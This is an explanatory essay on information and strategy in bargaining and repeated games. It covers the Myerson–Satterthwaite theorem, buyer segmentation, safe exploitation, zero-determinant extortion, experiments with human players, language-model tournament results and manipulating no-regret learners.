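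Knowing more is most dangerous when interests partly conflict. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* finds that each player gains from knowing more. At the other extreme, *Positive value of information in games* identifies games in which more information benefits everyone, because the players can reach one outcome that is best for all of them. Bargaining falls between the two, since both sides want a deal but disagree about the terms.

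### Trades that fail because neither side knows enough

When neither side knows the other's limit, they can miss deals that both would want. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and the two valuations are independent and drawn from overlapping ranges, no bargaining procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen unless an outsider puts in money or someone is forced to take part.

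Both sides have a reason to misstate their valuations. A buyer who values the machine at 100 can pretend that it is worth only 80 to him, so a procedure that gets him to tell the truth must leave him at least as well off as pretending would. The same is true of a seller with a low cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that these rewards for honesty add up to more than the gains from the trades.

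For example, suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Each side writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In the best-known equilibrium, the seller writes 25 plus two-thirds of her cost, and the buyer writes about 8.3 plus two-thirds of his value. A seller with a cost of 60 writes 65. A buyer who values the machine at 100 writes 75, and they trade at 70. A buyer who values it at 80 writes about 61.7, so they don't trade, and a surplus of 20 is lost.

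In this equilibrium, trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. That captures about 84% of the possible surplus, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can do better on average in this case.

Now suppose the seller can predict each buyer's limit and make a final offer. She sells to the second buyer for 79, a deal that would not have happened otherwise. It creates a surplus of 20, and she keeps 19 of it. She also charges the first buyer 99 instead of 70, which takes 29 from someone who would have had a deal anyway.

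### Sorting buyers by what they would pay

Buyers can be better off when a seller knows part of what they would pay than when she knows all of it or none of it. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and buyers value it at 1, 2 or 3, with equal numbers of each. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, a price of 1 earns an average of 1 per buyer, a price of 2 earns 4/3 because two-thirds of the buyers pay it, and a price of 3 earns 1, so she charges 2. Buyers who value the product at 1 don't buy it, and those who value it at 3 gain 1 each, an average of 1/3 across all buyers.

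If the seller can predict every buyer's value exactly, she charges each of them that amount. Everyone buys, she earns an average of 2, and the buyers gain nothing.

Suppose there are six buyers, two with each of the three values, and someone else sorts them into two groups before the seller sets her prices. She knows which values each group contains but cannot tell the buyers within a group apart.

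- Group A has both buyers who value the product at 1, one who values it at 2 and one who values it at 3. A price of 1 earns 4, a price of 2 also earns 4, and a price of 3 earns 3. So charging 1 is as good for her as anything else.
- Group B has the remaining two buyers, who value it at 2 and 3. A price of 2 earns 4 and a price of 3 earns 3, so she charges 2.

If she charges Group A the lower of its two best prices, everyone who values the product gets it. She earns 8 from the six buyers, or 4/3 per buyer, the same as with a single price. The buyers in Group A gain 0, 0, 1 and 2, and those in Group B gain 0 and 1, for a total of 4, or 2/3 each. This is twice what they gained before.

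This sorting is a small case of a general result. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that some way of sorting buyers can produce any division of the gains in which the buyers as a whole don't lose, the seller earns at least what a single price would give her, and the total doesn't exceed the value of serving everyone. These buyers accept any price up to their value, so the seller is choosing against something like nature. Her minimum then follows from Blackwell's point, since she can always ignore the groups.

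The method for favouring the buyers forms a group from everyone with the lowest value and the same fraction of each higher-value type. That fraction, one half for the six buyers, is just large enough to make the seller indifferent between the lowest price and her usual single price. The method then repeats these steps with the remaining buyers, starting from the next-lowest value.

The seller's indifference also means that the buyers' gains can depend on how she breaks ties. Suppose there are 18 buyers, six each with values of 1, 2 and 3, split into three groups. The first group has six buyers at 1, two at 2 and four at 3, and she earns 12 by charging 1, 2 or 3. The second has one buyer at 2 and two at 3, and she earns 6 by charging 2 or 3. The third has three buyers at 2, and she earns 6 by charging 2. She earns 24 in total whether she always charges the lowest of the best prices or always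 the highest, but the buyers gain 12 in the first case and nothing in the second.

| How the seller sets her price | Seller's average | Buyers' average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 2 for everyone | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Each buyer's exact value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two groups, priced at 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Three groups, lowest of the best prices | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Three groups, highest of the best prices | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 |

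Whoever sorts the buyers could avoid the tie by putting slightly fewer high-value buyers in the low-price groups, which would cost the buyers very little.

*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to a side claim in the original paper, that any outcome can also come from sorting buyers into just one group for each price. The main theorem still holds, and one group for each price is enough for it unless a single-price seller would earn the same from every possible price.

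A seller who controlled the data would never choose the two groups, because she earns 50% more by predicting each buyer exactly. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might choose a sorting like this if regulators pressed it to look after consumers, but that a company selling the data would have reason to sell as much of it as possible. They also point out that the sorting treats identical buyers differently. Of the two buyers who value the product at 3, one pays 1 and the other pays 2, so a buyer who understood the system would have a reason to hide his true value, even from someone trying to help him.

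### When there is nothing to agree on

In a zero-sum game there is no surplus to discover, so a model of the other player can only help one player take from the other. Each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the other does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time, and the value is zero. Playing this way prevents average losses, but it also wins nothing on average from a player who makes mistakes.

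Suppose the counterpart plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the best response is to play paper every time, which scores an average of 0.25 points per round. But a counterpart who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

A more careful player could play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. Against the predicted counterpart, this wins an average of 1/6 per round, two-thirds of what the best response wins. The most it can lose on average is 1/3 per round instead of 1. Mixing the best response with the equilibrium strategy would win only 1/12 per round for the same maximum average loss.

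Researchers call this safe exploitation, in the game-theoretic sense of the word. One standard method, the restricted Nash response, has the player solve a modified game in which the counterpart must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. At p = 0 the solution is the equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is the full best response. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that this amounts to choosing the best response among strategies whose worst-case loss stays under some limit.

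Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested a version of this on Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. Against one counterpart, p = 0.5 kept 46% of the gain from a full best response but only 6% of its exposure to a counterattack. Their program sets p during play. It counts how often the counterpart takes each action, and treats a habit as a weakness only once the statistical evidence is strong. Before using a new strategy, the program calculates how much a perfect counter-strategy could win against it, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. A wrong model of the counterpart can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected losses above the limit.

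Once play had settled, the program won 6.2 times as much per hand against 24 scripted opponents as a more cautious program that waited for enough evidence to act decisively. A program that mixed the full best response into its equilibrium play exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. The weakness of Li and Huang's method is that it needs a lot of evidence. In a larger version of the game, short matches often ended before it had found anything to exploit.

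Such guarantees usually also depend on knowing an equilibrium strategy, and nobody can calculate one exactly for full-scale poker. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, instead measure safety against the worst-case result of the player's own approximate equilibrium strategy.

All of these methods protect the player doing the exploiting, but in bargaining they may not restrain her at all. *Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019) extends the approach to games that are not zero-sum. The player assumes that the counterpart will follow her forecast with probability p and will otherwise best-respond to her. She then picks the strategy with the highest average payoff among those whose worst case is at most a set amount below what she can guarantee herself.

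In the demand game with 100 to share, she can't guarantee herself anything, because he might demand all of it, so the limit on risk rules out none of her possible demands. Suppose she forecasts that he will demand 20. Demanding 80 gets her 80 whether he follows the forecast or best-responds by demanding whatever she leaves. Demanding 99 gets her 99 if he best-responds and nothing if he follows the forecast. She should therefore demand 80 if she thinks the forecast has more than about a 19% chance of being right, and 99 if she thinks it has less. A counterpart who best-responds is the most dangerous kind in poker, but in this game he settles for the remainder.

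### What people agreed to when they knew each other's prizes

Most of these results assume that people care only about their own payoffs. In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* (1979), Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf tested whether knowing the other side's payoff changes what people agree to. Pairs of participants at separate computer terminals exchanged messages and offers about how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize. Pairs that failed to agree got nothing.

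In one of the games, the first player's prize was $1.25 and the second player's was $3.75. Nash's solution gives each player 50 tickets regardless of the size of the prizes, because it doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's satisfaction. Whether the players know each other's prizes should also make no difference.

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews average results from pairs who bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. The eight pairs who knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost evenly, with a difference of 2.5 tickets. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets, a split of about 67 to 33. Equal expected winnings would have required 75 to 25. When both prizes were $1, both groups divided the tickets almost evenly. So when the prizes differed, knowing both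 moved the deal towards equal expected winnings, at the expense of the player with the larger prize.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had a player with a $20 prize bargain with a player with a $5 prize. Each player always knew their own prize, and the experiment varied whether they also knew the other's. According to Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, a group of agreements with equal expected winnings appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Knowing both prizes did not raise the $20 player's average winnings.

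The $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached a deal, but reached fewer deals. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of negotiations that failed. The instructions told both players who knew what in only half of the negotiations.

| Who knew both prizes | Failed when both were told who knew what | Failed when they were not told |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
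| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The highest failure rate, 33%, came when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and neither had been told what the other knew. The $5 player could not tell whether the $20 player's doubts about the $5 prize were honest or a tactic. When the players had not been told who knew what, the $5 players got better terms but failed to reach agreement more often, so their average winnings did not change.

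These experiments are a limited test of extraction. Participants learned how much the other person stood to win, but everyone already knew the other's limit, since any number of tickets was better than none. Both sides could also keep making offers until time ran out, so neither had the sole right to make a final offer. But the results show that people can use knowledge of a counterpart's payoff to argue for an equal share.

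Roth first expected ordinary strategic reasoning to explain the shift, since players who know more have more strategies available. To check this, he, Malouf and Murnighan ran a version in which players learned the value of each other's prizes in an artificial currency instead of money. The two versions were strategically equivalent, but learning the values in the artificial currency did not change the outcomes in the same way. Roth concluded that the effect was partly social and depended on which demands both players saw as credible.

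Roth and Françoise Schoumaker later studied where that credibility comes from. Participants with prizes of $10 and $40 played 15 rounds against computer programs they thought were other people. The programs pushed some groups towards equal tickets and others towards equal expected winnings. Participants then played ten rounds against each other, and each could see how the other had done in the last five rounds against the programs. Roth reports that the results supported the idea that information works by changing what people expect the other side to accept.

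The design came from a thought experiment in which a man always gets 80% when he bargains, because all his counterparts secretly work for the experimenter and never ask for more than 20%. He has come to expect 80%, and newspapers have written about his record. Someone who knows that record and now has to bargain with him for real money may do best to ask for 20%, even though the man has never made a commitment of any kind.

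## How can one player extort another in a repeated game?

People may settle for 20% when dealing with someone whose record shows that he always gets 80%. In a repeated game, a player can build such a record against a single counterpart over the rounds, until giving in is the counterpart's best option.

The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played over many rounds. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. When the game has no known end, a player who defects to earn more now can lose the other's cooperation later. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who use it always cooperate, so each earns 3 points a round.

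In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a simple strategy can force an unfair split in this game, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. Their strategies consist of four numbers, the probabilities that a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An opponent with a longer memory gains no advantage from it, because whatever strategy the opponent uses, the player scores the same as against some strategy that looks back only one round.

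### Forcing a relation between the scores

Over a long game, let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the shares of rounds in which both players cooperate, only she cooperates, only he cooperates, and both defect. Let p1, p2, p3 and p4 be her probabilities of cooperating after each of these outcomes.

She cooperates in a share v1 + v2 of all rounds. But every move of hers after the first depends on the round before it, so over a long game this share must also equal p1v1 + p2v2 + p3v3 + p4v4. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

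(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0

The counterpart's behaviour can change the four shares, but the equation still holds. The two average scores depend on the same shares:

her score = 3v1 + 0v2 + 5v3 + 1v4

his score = 3v1 + 5v2 + 0v3 + 1v4

She controls the four numbers that multiply the shares in the first equation. If she sets each of them to a × (her payoff) + b × (his payoff) + c for that outcome, with the same a, b and c each time, the left side adds up to a × (her score) + b × (his score) + c, which must equal zero. This forces the two scores onto a fixed line, and he can only choose where on it they end up.

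This short argument comes from the mathematician Ethan Akin. The strategies are called "zero-determinant" because Press and Dyson's own proof sets a determinant to zero.

Her four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out many relations but leaves some surprising ones. She can fix his score at 2, for example, by cooperating with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in two-thirds of the rounds, and he earns 3 × 2/3 = 2. If he always defects, she cooperates in a quarter of them, and he earns 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. Press and Dyson showed that she can hold him to any score from 1 to 3. She cannot fix her own score, which with these probabilities is about 3.67 if he always cooperates and 0.75 if he always defects.

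### Taking three times his gain

An extortionate strategy forces the relation

her score − 1 = k × (his score − 1)

with k greater than 1. Both players can get 1 by defecting throughout, so k says how many times larger her gain over that baseline is than his. For k = 3, she works out the following for each outcome.

| Last round | Her payoff − 1 | 3 × (his payoff − 1) | Difference | Her chance of cooperating next |
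|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 6 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 12 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −3 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the differences by 26 turns them into usable probabilities. Any divisor of 13 or more would work, and a larger one makes her react more slowly to what he does.

If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She earns 41/11, or about 3.73, and he earns 21/11, or about 1.91. If he cooperates at random half the time, she earns 2.56 and he earns 1.52. If he never cooperates, both earn 1. He can raise his score only by raising hers three times as much, so his best reply is to cooperate in every round. She then earns more than the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation, and he earns less.

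The more she demands, the less he gains by cooperating, which limits her to some extent. With k = 10 she could earn about 4.13, but he would get only 1.31 for cooperating fully, so he has little reason to do it. With k = 1 the split is equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

Press and Dyson also simulated a counterpart who started out uncooperative and kept making small changes to his strategy that raised his score. Against an extortionate strategy with k = 5, he ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

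The seller who charged 99 for the machine needed to know the buyer's limit, but an extortioner doesn't need to predict the other player's next move, because the relation between their scores holds whatever he does. To get the high score, she only has to be right that he will adjust his play to raise his own score.

### A counterpart who understands

Press and Dyson call a player who only adjusts in this way "evolutionary". He may be very good at finding higher scores, but he treats her strategy as fixed. A player with a theory of mind realises that she has a strategy and could change it in response to him. He then faces an ultimatum game, in which her unfair division is the offer.

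He refuses by defecting. Against the strategy with k = 3, this lowers his score by 0.91 a round compared with full cooperation, and hers by 2.73. If ten rounds of defecting persuaded her to accept equal terms, he would gain 1.09 in every later round and be ahead after nine of them. So he may have good reason to defect even though cooperating earns him the most against her current strategy. This works as bargaining only if she is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, his resistance only lowers both their scores.

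Her best approach therefore depends on whether she thinks he merely adapts or understands what she is doing. Press and Dyson advise her to leave the strategy running if he merely adapts. If he understands, she should watch for signs of refusal and consider lowering k, perhaps to 1. Leaving the strategy running is a commitment, and like Schelling's other commitments, it can fail if both sides make it.

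If two extortioners both use k = 3, for example, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both earn 1. Neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected, so after the first such round they both defect forever.

Press and Dyson suggest a better arrangement for two players who both know about these strategies, in which each fixes the other's score at 3. One strategy that does this always cooperates after the counterpart cooperates. After the counterpart defects, it cooperates with probability 1/3 if it had cooperated in that round and 2/3 if both had defected. The counterpart earns 3 even if he defects in every round, so he gains nothing by defecting. Either player can also punish the other by changing strategy, so each side's power over the other supports an agreement that both value.

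### Why extortion does not spread

The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, admired the result but complained of the hype and misinterpretation around it. The word "dominate" in Press and Dyson's title is easy to misread. An extortioner never scores less than her counterpart, but she does not necessarily score well.

The difference matters when players meet many others and copy whoever is doing best. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, studied this with a mirror image of extortion that they call a generous strategy. It measures both scores against the 3 from mutual cooperation instead of the 1 from mutual defection:

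3 − her score = k × (3 − his score)

Whenever the two fall short of full cooperation, the generous player loses more than he does. With k = 1.5, she can force this relation by cooperating with probabilities 1, 1/13, 1 and 2/13. Solving the equations for this strategy and for the extortionate one with k = 3 gives these average scores:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
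| Extortioner earns | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Generous player earns | 1.29 | 3.00 |

The extortioner beats the generous player in their direct match, 1.86 to 1.29, and so comes out ahead if they are the whole population. But against either type of opponent, the generous player earns more than an extortioner would. In a group of four, a lone generous player earns the same average as the three extortioners, and in a larger group she earns more. Her advantage grows as others copy her.

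Stewart and Plotkin proved a much more general version of this. In a population of N players, selection does not favour replacing a generous strategy with any other if k is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). This limit is just under 2 in a large population, so successful players are only moderately generous. The proof assumes that selection is weak, meaning that differences in score only slightly affect who copies whom.

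Simulated populations of 100 that began with extortionate strategies evolved towards generous ones. When new strategies could be any rule based on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Extortion did well only in very small populations. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* finds that extortion can still play a temporary role by helping a population move from selfish strategies to more cooperative ones.

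### Extorting people

These results assume that players copy successful strategies or try to raise their own scores. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program for real money, earning 50, 30, 10 or 0 cents a round. The researchers did not tell them how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

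The strongly extortionate program enforced k = 3, and a milder one enforced k = 1.5. Two other programs were generous to the same degrees. Participants could earn the most against any of the four programs by cooperating in every round.

| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 23.5 cents |
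| Strongly generous | 23.7 cents |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory requires, and both generous programs earned less. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Against a fully cooperative player, the strongly extortionate program would have earned about 37 cents a round, nearly twice what it got. Participants earned an average of €7.65 against the strongly extortionate program and €16.78 against the strongly generous one, not counting a €10 show-up fee.

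Participants cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing generosity. A participant who cooperated 10% less lost 1.1 cents a round but cost the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as punishment, and over half the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

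Some participants may not have had time to learn what paid best. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports, by contrast, that extortion earned more than generosity when people played for long enough and knew that their counterpart was a computer. After people had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's account, since refusing to cooperate makes little sense against a program that will not change its strategy. It also suggests that a machine may extort people more easily if they know it is a machine,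 though people may also care less about being treated unfairly by one.

Human extortioners also do better when they have power over the other person. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group played with two partners and, in one version, could replace a partner. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 extorted their partners. These 13 earned 27.1 cents on average, while the other 16 earned 22.1. The extorted partners earned 16.1 cents, instead of the 22.1 they would have earned with someone who did not extort. The threat of replacement makes refusing much more costly.

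Without such an advantage, extortion tends to fail. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that players who behaved like extortioners earned less than generous ones, unless the experimenters paid a bonus for earning more than one's partner.

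### Language models in the same game

A language model can play this game from a written description of the rules and the moves so far. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments, most of them against ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each round, the match had a fixed chance of ending, which the models knew. After each phase of a tournament, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

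Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted most to the conditions. When the chance of the match ending was 10% a round, it cooperated in 85% of its moves. At 75%, a match lasted little more than one round on average, so a player had little reason to fear retaliation. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves under that condition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96%. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out.

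Gemini was not an extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as ruthless towards cooperators. The next table gives the models' cooperation rates in a tournament that also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, with the k = 3 extortioner for comparison. The last column shows what the extortioner and the model would earn in a long game if the model always followed these rates.

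| Player | After both cooperated | After being betrayed | After betraying | After both defected | Extortioner's score, model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 84.6% | 50% | 26.9% | 0% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 3.02, 1.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 2.15, 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 1.58, 1.19 |

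An extortioner breaks off mutual cooperation about 14% of the time, but none of the models did so more than 2% of the time. Gemini's ruthlessness appeared after cooperation had broken down. If it had defected against a cooperator, it usually defected again, whereas Claude usually went back to cooperating. Claude's forgiveness would make it the easiest of the three to extort. The last column is only a rough guide, because these rates are averages over many different counterparts and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once.

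The models also wrote a short reason for each move. In about three-quarters of a coded sample, these reasons referred to the counterpart's likely behaviour. But the two language models that coded the sample disagreed about what counts as modelling a counterpart. One required a guess about his type of strategy, such as tit-for-tat, while the other accepted any reaction to his past moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a finer measure. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, it estimates the probability the model assigns to its counterpart always cooperating, and the probability that the model will defect. These estimates can be used to check whether the model recognises a cooperator before deciding to exploit him.

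Several other experiments find models that cooperate more than a pure best-responder would. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), models played against 240 classic strategies and did about as well as the best of them. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliated when provoked, forgave, and adjusted within a few rounds when a counterpart changed strategy. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless its counterpart always cooperated, which is odd because a constant cooperator is the most profitable player to exploit.

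The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models on 38 games, including four ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the length announced in advance. Models differed widely across the cooperation games, where OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

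| Model | After the counterpart cooperated | After the counterpart defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 Nano exploits cooperators, but it hardly needs to model them because it defects against everyone. Always defecting earns 5 points a round against a player who never retaliates, but little more than 1 against one who plays tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro plays more like someone who plans ahead. It cooperated in more than 54% of moves in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its counterpart could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, well above the 10% to 20% typical of people.

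A company's earlier models are a poor guide to how cooperative its later ones will be. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The newest large models played each fixed strategy only once per game, so their individual figures are imprecise. Cooperative models did not demand less in the bargaining games, so cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a weak guide to how a model will negotiate.

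Findings also differ on how much models respond to the prospect of future rounds. Gemini's behaviour in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments depended heavily on it, but *CoopEval* (2026) found that changing the probability of further rounds made no real difference to how much the models it tested cooperated in repeated play.

Neither Payne and Alloui-Cros nor Affonso included an extortionate strategy among the fixed counterparts, so they did not directly test how a model responds to one. By a rough calculation, a player who always followed Affonso's two rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in a long game against the k = 3 extortioner would earn about 1.10 a round, and the extortioner would earn 1.29. The player would rarely cooperate after a defection, so it would in effect refuse the ultimatum and earn about 0.81 less a round than if it gave in.

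## Can a learning system be steered by a player who models how it learns?

Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma works only against a player who keeps adjusting to raise their own score. Many programs do this, including learning algorithms that companies use to bid for advertising space and set prices. Many of these algorithms use well-known rules to choose their next action from past results, so anyone who knows the rule can work out how today's offers will change tomorrow's bids.

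### Learning without regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a program chooses between A and B in each of four rounds. A gives 1 point in rounds 1, 3 and 4, and B gives 1 point in round 2. Always choosing A would have scored 3 points, so the program's regret is 3 minus its own score.

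One standard algorithm, exponential weights, gives every option a weight and chooses each with a probability proportional to its weight. In the simplest version, an option's weight doubles whenever its payoff is 1, even if the algorithm chose something else.

| Round | Option that pays | Weights of A and B | Chance of choosing the option that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | B | 2, 1 | 1/3 |
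| 3 | A | 2, 2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | A | 4, 2 | 2/3 |

The program earns 2 on average, so its regret is 1, or 0.25 a round. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the payoffs are. Exponential weights achieves this if the weights change more slowly in longer games. A bound in Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) implies that a version tuned for 10,000 rounds and two options has an average regret below 0.017 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

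The random element is essential because a hostile counterpart who could predict the program's choices could always set the reward to 0 for the chosen option and 1 for the other. The program would earn nothing, while one of the two options would have had a reward of 1 in at least half the rounds.

Regret is calculated against the counterpart's actual moves, without accounting for how the counterpart would have reacted to different choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating against any given move, so a no-regret program that simply picks a move each round will end up defecting almost always, even against tit-for-tat. A counterpart can't extort such a program for long or get it to cooperate.

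### What a leader can count on

In other games, a no-regret learner is easier to lead. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a player facing one can earn, on average, at least nearly what she would earn by committing to a strategy first. She plays that strategy in every round, and the learner learns the best response to it. If two responses are equally good for the learner, she shifts her strategy slightly so that the one she prefers becomes strictly better for the learner.

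Suppose the follower in the earlier example of two competing firms uses a no-regret algorithm. If the leader produces 60 every round, the algorithm will learn to produce 30, and the leader will earn about 1,800 a round instead of 1,600, without having to announce its plan or bind itself to it. A human rival might produce 40 for a while to punish the leader, but the algorithm only adjusts toward the output that would have earned the most.

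The result requires a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than she would by committing to a strategy in a single game.

Deng and colleagues also showed that a player who models the learner cannot do better than the leader's payoff in zero-sum games or when the learner has only two options, but sometimes can when it has three.

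### Free now, expensive later

The best-known way to steer a learning system involves a seller and a buyer. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies buyers whose algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they almost never choose an option whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best option. Exponential weights and several other common no-regret algorithms have this property.

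In their example, half of the buyers value the item at 25, a quarter value it at 50 and a quarter at 100. The seller cannot tell them apart. A fixed price of 25, 50 or 100 earns her an average of 25 a round, or 30,000 over 1,200 rounds.

Instead, the seller lets buyers either stay out or bid 100, and they learn the price of a winning bid only after they bid. The price is zero for the first 600 rounds and 100 after that. Each kind of buyer keeps a running total of what bidding would have earned him in every round so far, and bids as long as the total is positive.

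- At a value of 25, the total reaches 15,000 halfway through and then falls by 75 a round, so he stops at round 800.
- At a value of 50, it reaches 30,000 and then falls by 50 a round, so he keeps bidding until the end.
- At a value of 100, it never falls, so he always bids.

The seller earns 100 in each of the 200 rounds up to round 800, and in half of the 400 rounds after that. Her total is 40,000. The buyers with values of 25 and 50 gain nothing, and those with a value of 100 gain 15,000. If she had charged 25 throughout, the buyers would have gained 30,000 in total.

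The buyer who pays 100 for something worth 50 to him has no regret in the technical sense, because he earns zero overall, the same as if he had never bid. Braverman and colleagues point out that his behaviour is less foolish than it looks, because he doesn't know the seller's plan and can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary.

The seller can get as close as she likes to 60,000, the full value of the item to the buyers over all 1,200 rounds, by offering more possible bids and timing the free and expensive periods carefully. The same scheme works whatever the buyers' values are, so she needs to know how they learn but doesn't need to estimate what any of them would pay.

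Her scheme needs buyers who will bid more than the item is worth to them. Against mean-based buyers who never do this, she can set a minimum bid of 50, lower it to 25 after 400 rounds, and charge winners what they bid. The buyers with a value of 100 keep bidding 50 until the end, because 50 has the higher average payoff over past rounds. This earns her 35,000, which is still more than any fixed price would earn.

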